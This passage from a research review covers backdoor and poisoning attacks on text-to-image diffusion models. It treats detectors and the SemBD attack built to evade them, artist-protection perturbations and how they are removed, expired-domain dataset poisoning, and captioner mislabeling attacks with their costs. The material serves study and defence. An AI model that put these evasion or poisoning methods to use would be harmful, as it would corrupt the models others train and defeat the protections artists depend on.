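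One possible reason is that the trigger is rare only as a whole. No clean caption contains the full list of elements, but each phrase in it is an ordinary description that clean images also train the model on. Also, if training runs for a fixed number of steps, each planted image comes up less often in a larger set. If the share of planted images is what matters, an attacker would need 1.2 million of them to reach 0.2% of a training set of 600 million, so the attack seems practical only against fine-tuning or small updates.

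Six images may be enough for some versions of the attack, however. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, put several elements into each planted image. With six images, one variant produced copies 0.23% of the time and another did so 12.73% of the time.

### Whether stronger models are easier to backdoor

Wang, Shen and colleagues expected better models to be more vulnerable, because a model that is good at combining the elements of a prompt should also be good at reassembling the copyrighted picture. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion with 10% poison. With Midjourney pictures as targets, the share of copies rose from 18% in version 1.1 to 48% in version 1.4, then dipped to 45% in version 1.5. With Pokémon pictures, it rose from 9% to 33%, then dipped to 31%. Version 1.5 had also scored slightly below 1.4 at combining elements in an earlier evaluation, which fits their explanation.

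All five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they trained, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of model or attack. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), with 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor activated in 96% of tests on faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 74% with the newer Stable Diffusion 2. On ImageNet the rates were 100% and 98%. These backdoors replace the output with a chosen type of image and don't depend on combining many elements, so a stronger model may be no more vulnerable to them.

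### A planted mark that spreads

The garbage-truck experiment by Pan and colleagues used an ordinary caption, so the training images with that caption included both real garbage trucks and marked images of other subjects. With poison in 10% of the training set, 54% of the pictures generated for this caption showed the mark and the wrong subject. Another 19% showed a garbage truck with the mark, although no real garbage truck in the training data had one. In total, 73% of the generated pictures had the mark, compared with about half of the training images with that caption. Pictures generated for other subjects gave no sign of the poisoning, with an FID of 22.88, compared with 22.91 for a clean model.

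Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification, and it can help defenders. They ran three existing poison detectors on the training images and then on the same number of images generated by the poisoned model. The detectors separated marked images from clean ones better on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, though the gain in AUC ranged from 0.001 to 0.252.

When less than about 5% of the original images were poisoned, the generated pictures were safer than the originals for training an image classifier, because the mark appeared mostly on real garbage trucks, whose label was correct. With 1% poisoned, the mark fooled a classifier trained on the original images 87% of the time, but one trained on the generated pictures only 0.65% of the time. Training on the generated pictures also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 99.4% to 96.9%. With 5% poisoned, the mark still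 fooled the second classifier 56% of the time. Training a classifier this way does not repair the image generator.

### Logos with and without a trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* describes planted images that change what a model generates even when the prompt contains no trigger. The attacker blends a logo into existing pictures, leaves the captions unchanged, and uploads the collection for others to use in fine-tuning. The researchers also tested versions with a trigger, in which the logo appeared only alongside the phrase "4K, high quality" or only on backpacks. The table shows how often SDXL then generated the logo.

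| Training images with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

When the attack used a trigger, poisoning 5% of the training images had about the same effect as putting the logo in all of them without a trigger. This is because every clean image normally weakens the attack by teaching the model that images usually have no logo, but a trigger leaves only the clean images that match it to do so.

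People and the AI model GPT-4o rarely rejected the altered pictures when they inspected them one at a time. A second model fine-tuned on pictures from the poisoned one also generated the logos. *SpectralCanary* (2026) later used the method to mark a Pokémon dataset, so that its owner could tell whether someone had trained on it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, the logos transferred less consistently than a faint pattern spread across every image.

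Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, put a nearly invisible logo in generated pictures. The logo became visible in 32% of cases when the user later edited the picture with another model. The attacker has to distribute a compromised model, and regenerating the picture's background stopped the attack 92% of the time.

### How well detectors find backdoors

Most recent detectors check each prompt as the model processes it. T2IShield looks for words that make the other words' attention maps resemble their own. NaviT2I hides one word at a time and measures how much the network's early activity changes. UFID varies the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay unusually similar.

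Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, introduced a detector called SET, which multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how much the layer's output changes:

$$\delta_\lambda=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)V,\;\mathrm{softmax}(S)V\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, and $V$ contains the tokens' values. SET learns the normal range of these changes from about 1,000 clean prompts and flags prompts whose changes fall outside it. Li and colleagues compared detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by AUC, the probability that a prompt with the trigger gets a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one. The IBA attack uses sentence structure as its trigger.

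| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (CDA version) | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| UFID | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| DAA-S | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| SET | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

Several detectors find BadT2I's trigger almost perfectly but do poorly on IBA. T2IShield scored 5.5% on IBA, far below chance, which means it nearly always rated triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Even SET classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly for IBA, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the prompts well, but the cut-off it had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

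*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack designed to evade such detectors. Its trigger is a meaning, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, which a user can express in many ways. The attacker edits the model's weights, so planted data alone would not be enough. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

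| Detector | Clean model (false alarms) | BadT2I | SemBD, one planted object | SemBD, several planted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 10% | 96% | 34% | 12% |
| UFID | 19% | 47% | 16% | 20% |
| T2IShield (FTT version) | 11% | 14% | 100% | 26% |
| T2IShield (CDA version) | 5% | 7% | 98% | 2% |

When the SemBD backdoor produced several objects instead of one, three of the four detectors flagged about as many prompts as they did on a clean model. But in SDXL, the backdoor also activated for 38% of prompts that left out the subject and 30% of those that left out the scene, so ordinary use could expose it.

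The CDA version of T2IShield detected BadT2I almost perfectly in the first comparison but flagged only 7% of its prompts in the second. BadT2I has more than one trigger, and the attack succeeded only 54% of the time in the second comparison, so the researchers may have tested quite different backdoors. A single detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

False alarms are also a problem. At the rates above, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, NaviT2I would flag nearly 1,000 harmless prompts for each prompt with a trigger.

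Neither comparison included the attacks by Naseh and colleagues or by Wang, Shen and colleagues, which need only planted data. Their triggers consist of ordinary words, so good results against an invisible-character trigger may not carry over to them. Prompt detectors can't identify the logo attack that has no trigger, because no particular prompt activates it.

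## Protective changes to images, and whether they can be removed

Someone can download an artist's work and fine-tune a model to copy their style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes about 20 artworks and less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics processor. To prevent it, an artist can add a faint change, called a protective perturbation, to each image before publishing it. A model trained on the altered images should then learn the wrong style.

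This defence suits fine-tuning because almost no other images compete with the altered ones. To change what "dog" means in a large model, an attacker has to outweigh hundreds of thousands of real dog images. If an artist is not well known, however, the 20 or so works in the fine-tuning set may be the only images that teach the model what the artist's name means, and the artist may have altered all of them. Repetition adds to the effect. In many of the Glaze tests, a model trained for 3,000 steps on 24 paintings, so it used each one at least 125 times. This is why a Glaze-type perturbation can work with 20 images in fine-tuning, although Nightshade needed about 800 to poison a common concept.

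### Glaze: shifting the latent towards another style

Glaze starts with an artwork $x$ and a target style $T$ that differs clearly from the artist's own. An existing image generator redraws the artwork in the target style, which gives a second picture, $\Omega(x,T)$. The program then searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\big\lVert \mathcal E(x+\delta)-\mathcal E(\Omega(x,T))\big\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

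As in Nightshade, $\mathcal E$ is the image encoder, and the second term penalises visible changes above a limit $p$, set to 0.05. Here, though, the target picture has the same subject and composition as the original, so bringing their latents closer mostly changes features related to style. Earlier methods shifted every feature at once, which used up much of the permitted change on shapes and positions.

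The latents don't have to match completely. Shan, Cryan and colleagues point out that a partial shift makes the model blend two styles, for example by drawing a realistic portrait with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes, and that such a poor imitation is of little use to a forger.

Researchers tested Glaze on 4 working artists and 195 historical ones by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each artist's work. Artists in a volunteer survey then compared originals with imitations for 13 of the artists tested. They rated the protection successful in 93% to 94% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% when the training images were unaltered. The rate was still above 90% when the forger's model used a different encoder from Glaze's, and 87% when only a quarter of the training images were protected. It also stayed above 85% when the researchers added noise to the images, compressed them, or tried to repair the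 resulting damage.

The raters counted an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture, so these rates are higher than they would be for style alone. Glaze also visibly alters the artwork. Over 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post work altered at the 0.05 limit, but only about a third would accept a limit of 0.2, where the changes are obvious.

### Anti-DreamBooth and Mist: raising the training error

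A second approach has no particular wrong style in mind. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced a method called AdvDM, which looks for the change that makes the denoiser's guesses as bad as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\;\mathbb E_{\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,\,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $z'_t$ is the noisy latent of the altered image, and $\eta$ limits how much any single colour value can change. AdvDM changes the pixels to raise the same error that training lowers by changing the weights. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes two ways such images can spoil fine-tuning. The model may learn the pattern of the perturbation instead of the subject, or it may fail to form a stable link between the subject and its new name.

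AdvDM calculates the error for a fixed denoiser, but DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights during fine-tuning, so an image that is hard for the original model may become easy. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, therefore set out to protect photographs $x_i$ of a person by solving two problems together:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*,x_i)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

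$L_{\text{DB}}$ is the loss that DreamBooth minimises, so $\theta^*$ stands for the weights a forger would get by training on the altered photographs. The protection should make those weights as bad as possible at handling the original photographs. Solving this exactly would require a new training run for every candidate change, so the best version of Anti-DreamBooth repeats three steps instead. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean photographs, uses that copy to strengthen the perturbations, and then trains the main model on the altered photographs.

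Van Le and colleagues tested this on 50 people from a public collection of faces, using four photographs of each. They also tested the case where the forger finds some clean photographs. In the table, similarity measures how closely the generated faces match the real person's, so a lower value means better protection.

| Altered photographs | Clean photographs | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the person |
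|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

With three clean photographs out of four, the protection had almost disappeared, whereas artists still rated Glaze successful 87% of the time at the same ratio. The difference may come largely from the measures, since an artist can reject an imitation for a small flaw in style that a face detector would not register. Glaze's altered images also all pull in a similar direction, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, because when Van Le and colleagues gave their perturbations a common target, the protection was hardly better than none, even with no clean photographs.

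Anti-DreamBooth was also weaker on a second collection, where the share of pictures without a detectable face rose only from 10% to 31%. Its changes are probably easier to see than Glaze's. The altered photographs had an average LPIPS distance of 0.21 from the originals, although the two papers may not calculate LPIPS exactly the same way.

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine the two approaches. Mist raises the denoiser's error and also pulls the latent towards that of a chosen picture $y$, a dense pattern made from the word "MIST":

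$$\max_{\delta}\;\; w\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]-\big\lVert\mathcal E(y)-\mathcal E(x+\delta)\big\rVert_2$$

The number $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. Liang and Wu tested the two terms separately and together on Van Gogh paintings, using DreamBooth and textual inversion, which trains only the vector of a new word. The table gives precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that could pass for members of the original set, so lower values mean stronger protection. For the "cropped" columns, they cut 64 pixels from each edge of the protected images, then enlarged the cropped images again before training.

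| What the perturbation does | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Raises the error | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Shifts the latent | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both ($w=10^4$) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Raising the error works best against textual inversion, which doesn't change the denoiser used to compute the perturbation. Shifting the latent works better against DreamBooth, which changes the denoiser but not the encoder. Cropping weakened every version, and against DreamBooth it removed most of the protection. These results cover one very famous painter, with 50 generated pictures per setting, so small differences in the table mean little.

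### PhotoGuard and protection against editing

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which people often mention alongside these tools but which has a different purpose. It is meant to stop someone from using an image generator to alter a photograph, for instance by placing the people in it somewhere else. This kind of editing involves no training, so the perturbation only has to disrupt one pass of the picture through a finished model, rather than a model that adapts to the picture over hundreds of steps.

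Shan, Cryan and colleagues argue that PhotoGuard can't prevent style imitation because it suppresses all the information in an image without focusing on style. Liang and Wu say it fails against textual inversion. But in later tests, described below, PhotoGuard's encoder method severely disrupted textual inversion when its target was the latent of an unrelated picture. The choice of target may therefore matter more than the tool's intended purpose.

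Ordinary compression removes PhotoGuard's protection fairly easily. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that saving a protected picture at a JPEG quality between 95% and 85% was enough to make it editable again. *MIRAGE* (2026) targets a commercial editing service's safety filter rather than the image generator. It alters a photograph so that the filter misclassifies it as forbidden content and the service refuses the request. This worked more than 88% of the time on several commercial services, but it doesn't protect against someone who fine-tunes an open model at home, where there is no such filter.

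### When and where the perturbations act during training

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that these perturbations disrupt learning mostly at low and middle noise levels, roughly the first 600 of the 1,000 steps.

This follows from the training loss. At the highest steps, the latent is almost pure noise, so the denoiser can get a loss near zero by returning its input as its prediction, whatever the picture shows. At the lowest steps, the latent contains almost no noise. The denoiser predicts values close to zero and the loss is high, but the prediction hardly depends on the prompt, so the error doesn't change the new word's vector. Training therefore changes the vector mainly at the steps in between. A program that raises the average error over all steps has the same bias, so most of its perturbation affects the low and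 middle steps.

The perturbations also change which parts of a picture the model learns from. When Styborski and colleagues trained on clean images, the loss fell mainly in the region of the new object. With altered images, it fell by the same proportion inside and outside that region, so training was also fitting the word's vector to the background. The limit on $\delta$ applies to each colour value separately, so the protection program can strengthen its effect by using the full allowance everywhere in the picture.

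The researchers based a defence on these findings. It compresses the images heavily as JPEGs, trains only on the noisier steps, and ignores errors outside the object. The table shows how similar the generated objects were to the real ones, as measured by a standard image-recognition network. The average covers six perturbation methods.

| Training method | Average of six | AdvDM | PhotoGuard's encoder method |
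|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noisier steps only | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Object region only | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Compression only | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Compression and noisier steps | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Ordinary training on clean images scored 0.46, so the full defence made up for all of the damage. (The same defence on clean images scored 0.48, which is a stricter comparison.)

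The results only partly support the timing explanation. As expected, skipping the less noisy steps more than doubled the score for AdvDM. It barely helped against PhotoGuard's encoder method, which also fits, because a shifted latent is wrong at every step. But for three of the six methods, skipping these steps on its own lowered the score. It worked much better after compression, perhaps because compression shrinks the shift in the latent until heavy noise can hide what remains.

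It is unclear how well this defence would work for a forger who wants an artist's style. A style fills the whole picture, so there is no object region to select. The noisier steps also determine layout more than detail, so a model trained only on them might learn an artist's compositions but not the brushwork.

### Ordinary image processing against the protections

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against a forger who uses only widely available tools. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images by each of five historical and five contemporary artists.

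In their most successful method, noisy upscaling, the forger adds random noise to the protected image and then runs it through an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures. The upscaler was trained on noisy examples, so it removes the noise along with most of the perturbation.

For each artist, the forger's model generated pictures for 10 prompts. Five people recruited online compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work, and said which was better in quality or closer in style. The forger's picture should win 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and close to 0% if it worked perfectly. With noisy upscaling, the median win rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The protection still had a small effect, but few customers would notice it.

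Glaze did badly even when the forger didn't use noisy upscaling. The forger's pictures won 30% of the comparisons, while Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply at most 10%. Their test simply used a different, popular fine-tuning program, and artists can't control which program a forger uses.

The Glaze team had also tested noise and found that protection stayed above 85%, but they trained a model on noisy images and then removed the noise from the pictures it generated, whereas Hönig and colleagues cleaned the images before training. Artists judged the original Glaze tests, while Hönig and colleagues used online raters because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. The online raters may have missed flaws that an artist would see, though Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people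 are the ones who buy art.

In one of their results, the forger could try four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt, and the forger's pictures matched or beat those from unprotected art. This result deserves less weight because the comparison model had only one attempt per prompt, so part of the forger's advantage comes from having more pictures to choose from.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team objected that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists whose work the model didn't already know. Noisy upscaling doesn't have this limit. With it, the forger's pictures won 42.2% of comparisons for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

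The protection also varied widely between artists, and was strongest for those the model already imitated badly. Artists have no easy way to tell how well it will work for them. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how well a given artwork will be protected.

Anti-DreamBooth's tests had already pointed to the same weakness. After JPEG compression at quality 30, the share of pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 8%, almost the same as with no protection. Van Le and colleagues say that compression weakens the defence only slightly, because an automatic score for picture quality stayed poor. But they didn't compress unprotected photographs for comparison, so the compression may have caused the poor score.

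### Why a faint change is easy to lose

A faint perturbation is powerful because many small changes to the pixels all push the latent the same way, and this is also its weakness. In the simplified calculation for Nightshade, $n$ changes of size $\varepsilon$ moved one number in the latent by $\varepsilon w n$, where $w$ is the size of the encoder's weights. Suppose that processing the image leaves changes of the same average size, but with a correlation of only $\rho$ with the original ones. The shift is then

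$$\Delta_{\text{processed}}\approx\rho\,\varepsilon\,w\,n$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the perturbation loses 90% of its effect, even though the picture differs from the original as much as before. A forger can therefore defeat the protection by replacing the chosen changes with random ones, without restoring the artwork exactly.

Measurements of JPEG compression fit this explanation. Styborski and colleagues found that, before compression, the distribution of the perturbations had two peaks, because most colour values had moved as far up or down as the limit allowed. After compression, the differences from the clean image formed a single bell-shaped curve, like random errors.

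Diffusion models can remove the protective perturbation as well as scramble it, because they have learned what ordinary pictures look like. When they rebuild an image from a noisy version, they tend to leave out anything that ordinary pictures don't contain. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, showed that this now takes little skill. They gave protected images to general models such as FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and GPT-4o with a prompt like "Denoise this image". With the open models, the forger can also choose how much noise to add first. More noise destroys more of the perturbation but also changes more of the picture.

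This worked in all eight case studies, which covered six protection schemes. Only three concerned the imitation of an artist's style, and the others included watermarks and protection against face manipulation. In a user study with Mist, the general models preserved the artworks better than purpose-built removal tools did.

### Detecting the perturbation and subtracting it

LightShed, the method of Foerster and colleagues, removes perturbations without redrawing the picture. Because anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, an attacker can run them on any number of images and compare the results with the originals. LightShed uses such examples to train a network that ignores the content of a picture and reproduces only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, it then measures the entropy of $\hat\delta$,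 which is roughly how much information the pattern contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the image as protected and subtracts the pattern:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones, which is much better than the filters tested in the Nightshade paper. A single trained network also recognised images from several protection tools, and Foerster and colleagues report that it effectively removed the perturbations from Nightshade images.

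The perturbations a protection tool produces share a regular structure because the tool solves the same kind of problem with the same encoder each time. Keeping the tool's code secret doesn't prevent an attacker from learning this structure, since the attacker needs only the tool's output. If a new tool produces a different pattern, the attacker can collect examples of that too.

### Publishing first

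An artist has to choose a perturbation before posting an image and can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A forger with one of those copies can try any removal method, including ones developed years later, so the perturbation protects the image only if it survives all of them. Hönig and colleagues add that posting a better-protected version doesn't solve the problem, because an internet archive may still hold the old one.

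Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models removed perturbations more effectively, so an image that was safe from the tools of 2023 may not be safe from those of 2026. They also tried designing perturbations to withstand their own removal method, for two protection schemes, but the method still removed them. They suggest hiding the changes in an image's broad, smooth variations, which are harder to remove than fine detail. However, they removed one watermark that does this by cropping just 0.7% of the picture.

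*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that perturbations that work well on the model they were designed for often do little to a model of a different design, so a forger may be able to avoid the protection by switching models. If that fails, the forger could try the removal tool the paper describes, which is based on a diffusion transformer, the newer type of denoiser.

Researchers continue to develop protections. *MetaCloak-JPEG* designs perturbations to survive compression, and *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) updates the perturbation and a stand-in for the forger's model together, much as Anti-DreamBooth does. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) tested a new removal method against four protections, including Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and SimAC. Against SimAC, the method lowered the FID of generated faces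 to 170, compared with 202 and 206 for two earlier removal methods.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) points out that a forger who controls the model can retrain part of it to resist perturbations, as a method called CAT does with the encoder and decoder. The paper therefore favours protection built into the model. GuardDoor, an existing example, retrains the encoder and decoder so that protected images come out as a fixed pattern. But such protection requires the developer's cooperation, and it can't affect older open models that people have already downloaded.

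Many artists also have years of unprotected work online. A forger needs only about 20 images and can use those older ones. *BlurGuard* acknowledges that perturbations also can't protect a photograph once a clean copy is public.

### The tool makers' replies

The Glaze team warns in its original paper and on its website that a future method might defeat the tool. The team also warns on the website that Glaze does little for styles that a model has already learned well, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime.

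After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, with what it called short-term changes to resist noisy upscaling. The team confirmed in a note about the update that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. But it argued that noisy upscaling also destroys part of the art, because the upscaler replaces many of the original pixels with guesses. Faces and textured work are damaged most, while flat colours and smooth surfaces show little damage, so cartoonists are more exposed to the attack than painters with heavy brushwork.

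This is a reasonable point, but the Glaze team first tested the attack with its own version of the upscaler, and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures. The team's note shows sample images from version 2.1 but gives no success rates. Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0 did not stop their methods, but report no test of 2.1. The latest version listed on Glaze's site, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, is 2.2, which the site describes only as supporting newer graphics processors.

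The two sides disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them, and says that artists can reprocess their images after each update.

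Which argument applies depends on what an artist would do without the tool. In the Glaze survey, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and about half of those had already reduced or removed it because of AI imitation, or expected to. An artist who would post anyway loses only some time and a little image quality by using weak protection, but it could do real harm to one who would otherwise have kept the work private.

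Another argument for these tools is that they make copying take more work. This argument is stronger for large-scale scraping than for a single forger, because a forger has to clean only about 20 artworks, while a developer may have to process more than a billion images. However, a developer could avoid most of that work by first running a fast detector such as LightShed and then cleaning only the images it flags.

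The developer might also leave the flagged images out. The Nightshade paper proposes the tool as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to use an image. An artist who made such a request wants the images left out, so detection would help that artist even if the perturbation never damaged a model. But this works only when the developer doesn't need those particular images. A forger who wants to copy one artist does need them, and so has a strong reason to remove the perturbation and use the images.

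## How poison could reach real training sets, and what has been observed

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers added the poison to the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get it past the software that collects, captions and filters a developer's images. The simplest route is to post poisoned images online, where that software may collect them. An attacker can also take over web addresses that a dataset already lists, cause the captioning model to write wrong captions, contribute to the human ratings that developers use late in training, or publish an add-on file that already contains the harmful change.

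### Expired domains in image datasets

Large public datasets such as LAION-400M contain web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the curators compiled the list. If a domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this split-view poisoning.

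The researchers looked for expired domains in 2022 and priced them in 2023. At those prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought, with minimum values in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
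| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | – |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |

These shares pose less of a threat when the attacker wants to change what "dog" produces, because the attacker can replace the pictures but not the captions, and so can use only pictures whose captions already mention dogs. In LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought about 204,000 images. If "dog" is as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 200 of those images have captions that mention dogs, out of about 400,000 in the whole dataset. An attacker could raise that share by looking for domains that hosted mostly dog pictures, such as those of breeders who have closed, instead of buying domains regardless of subject. Buying domains is better suited to narrower goals, such as making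 a model misclassify one chosen picture.

The researchers told the curators, and six datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, among them LAION-400M and both Conceptual Captions collections. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded.

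Checking downloaded images against their original hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched, so a strict check would discard about 62% of the available images. Hashes also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the curators first collected it.

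Some website owners deliberately swap the pictures they send to image collectors. TRT World describes Kudurru, a program from the startup Spawning that detects attempts to collect many images from a site. The owner can then block the collector or send it pictures that don't match the request. More than a thousand websites had joined when the report was published, before Nightshade's release.

### Images that mislead captioning models

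Replacing a dog picture with a cat picture at the same web address poisons the training data only if the developer keeps the old caption, and many developers now replace it. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 image generators released up to October 2024. Developers had documented the training data of ten, and every documented model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used machine-written captions. All the developers who used such captions, except OpenAI and Google, produced them with captioning models that anyone can download.

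Wu and colleagues turned this step into a way to plant poison. Their attacker starts with a picture of the destination concept, $x_r$, such as a statue, and a picture of the targeted concept, $x_t$, such as a cat. A program then searches for a faint change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{16}{255}$$

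Here $\phi$ is the captioning model's image encoder, and the limit applies to each colour value. People still see a statue, but the captioning model describes a cat. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the developer's own software produces the false caption. Because this creates a mislabelled pair, the attack, unlike Nightshade, doesn't depend on the image generator's encoder.

The researchers tested three open captioning models: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted a caption as wrong only if it named the targeted concept, left out the destination concept, and matched the cat picture better than the statue. The attack succeeded on 71% to 73% of images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89% to 93% of those from a collection of detailed photographs. Asking for longer or shorter captions made almost no difference.

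They then fine-tuned image generators on 12,500 pairs. For each of 25 concepts, the set included 125 altered pictures that had already misled the captioning model, so a quarter of the pairs were poisoned. The table shows how often CLIP failed to recognise the prompted concept. For comparison, the researchers also trained generators on unaltered pictures with false captions.

| Model | Altered pictures | Unaltered pictures, false captions |
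|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

FLUX's newer design offered no protection, which matters because most earlier experiments on common words used older models. Much smaller numbers of altered pictures also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which failed 58% of the time with 25 per concept and 82% with 50, compared with 9% for the clean model.

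But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Only 9,375 clean pairs remained. A word that appeared as often as "dog" does in LAION-Aesthetic would be in about nine of them, although the targeted concepts probably appeared in more, since they were among the 100 most common in their collections. The training settings imply that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on the whole set about 100 times and FLUX about 26 times.

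In one larger test, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, including 500 altered pictures for each of the 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the set. The failure rate was 97%, but they don't report the rate for a model trained the same way on clean data. Training lasted only 5,000 steps, so some failures may have occurred because the model had not yet learned to generate good images.

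The attack also works on commercial captioning services, whose models the attacker can't inspect. Pictures optimised for one captioning model misled others less than 1% of the time, so the researchers optimised each picture against eight open image encoders at once. These pictures misled Microsoft's Azure service 42% of the time and Google's Vertex 45% of the time. After fine-tuning on the successful pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 82% of prompts with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

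An attacker can find out which pictures work by paying for captions. At a success rate of 42%, getting 125 usable pictures takes about 300 attempts. With five queries per attempt, as in the paper, and Microsoft's price of $0.60 per thousand captions, this would cost less than a dollar. Microsoft told the researchers that the work had no security impact.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made the BLIP captioning model produce a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time by altering 7 of the 577 patches into which the model divides an image. The same alteration works on any picture. But the attacker needs full access to the captioning model, and Parekh didn't train an image generator on the results.

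### Defending the captioning step

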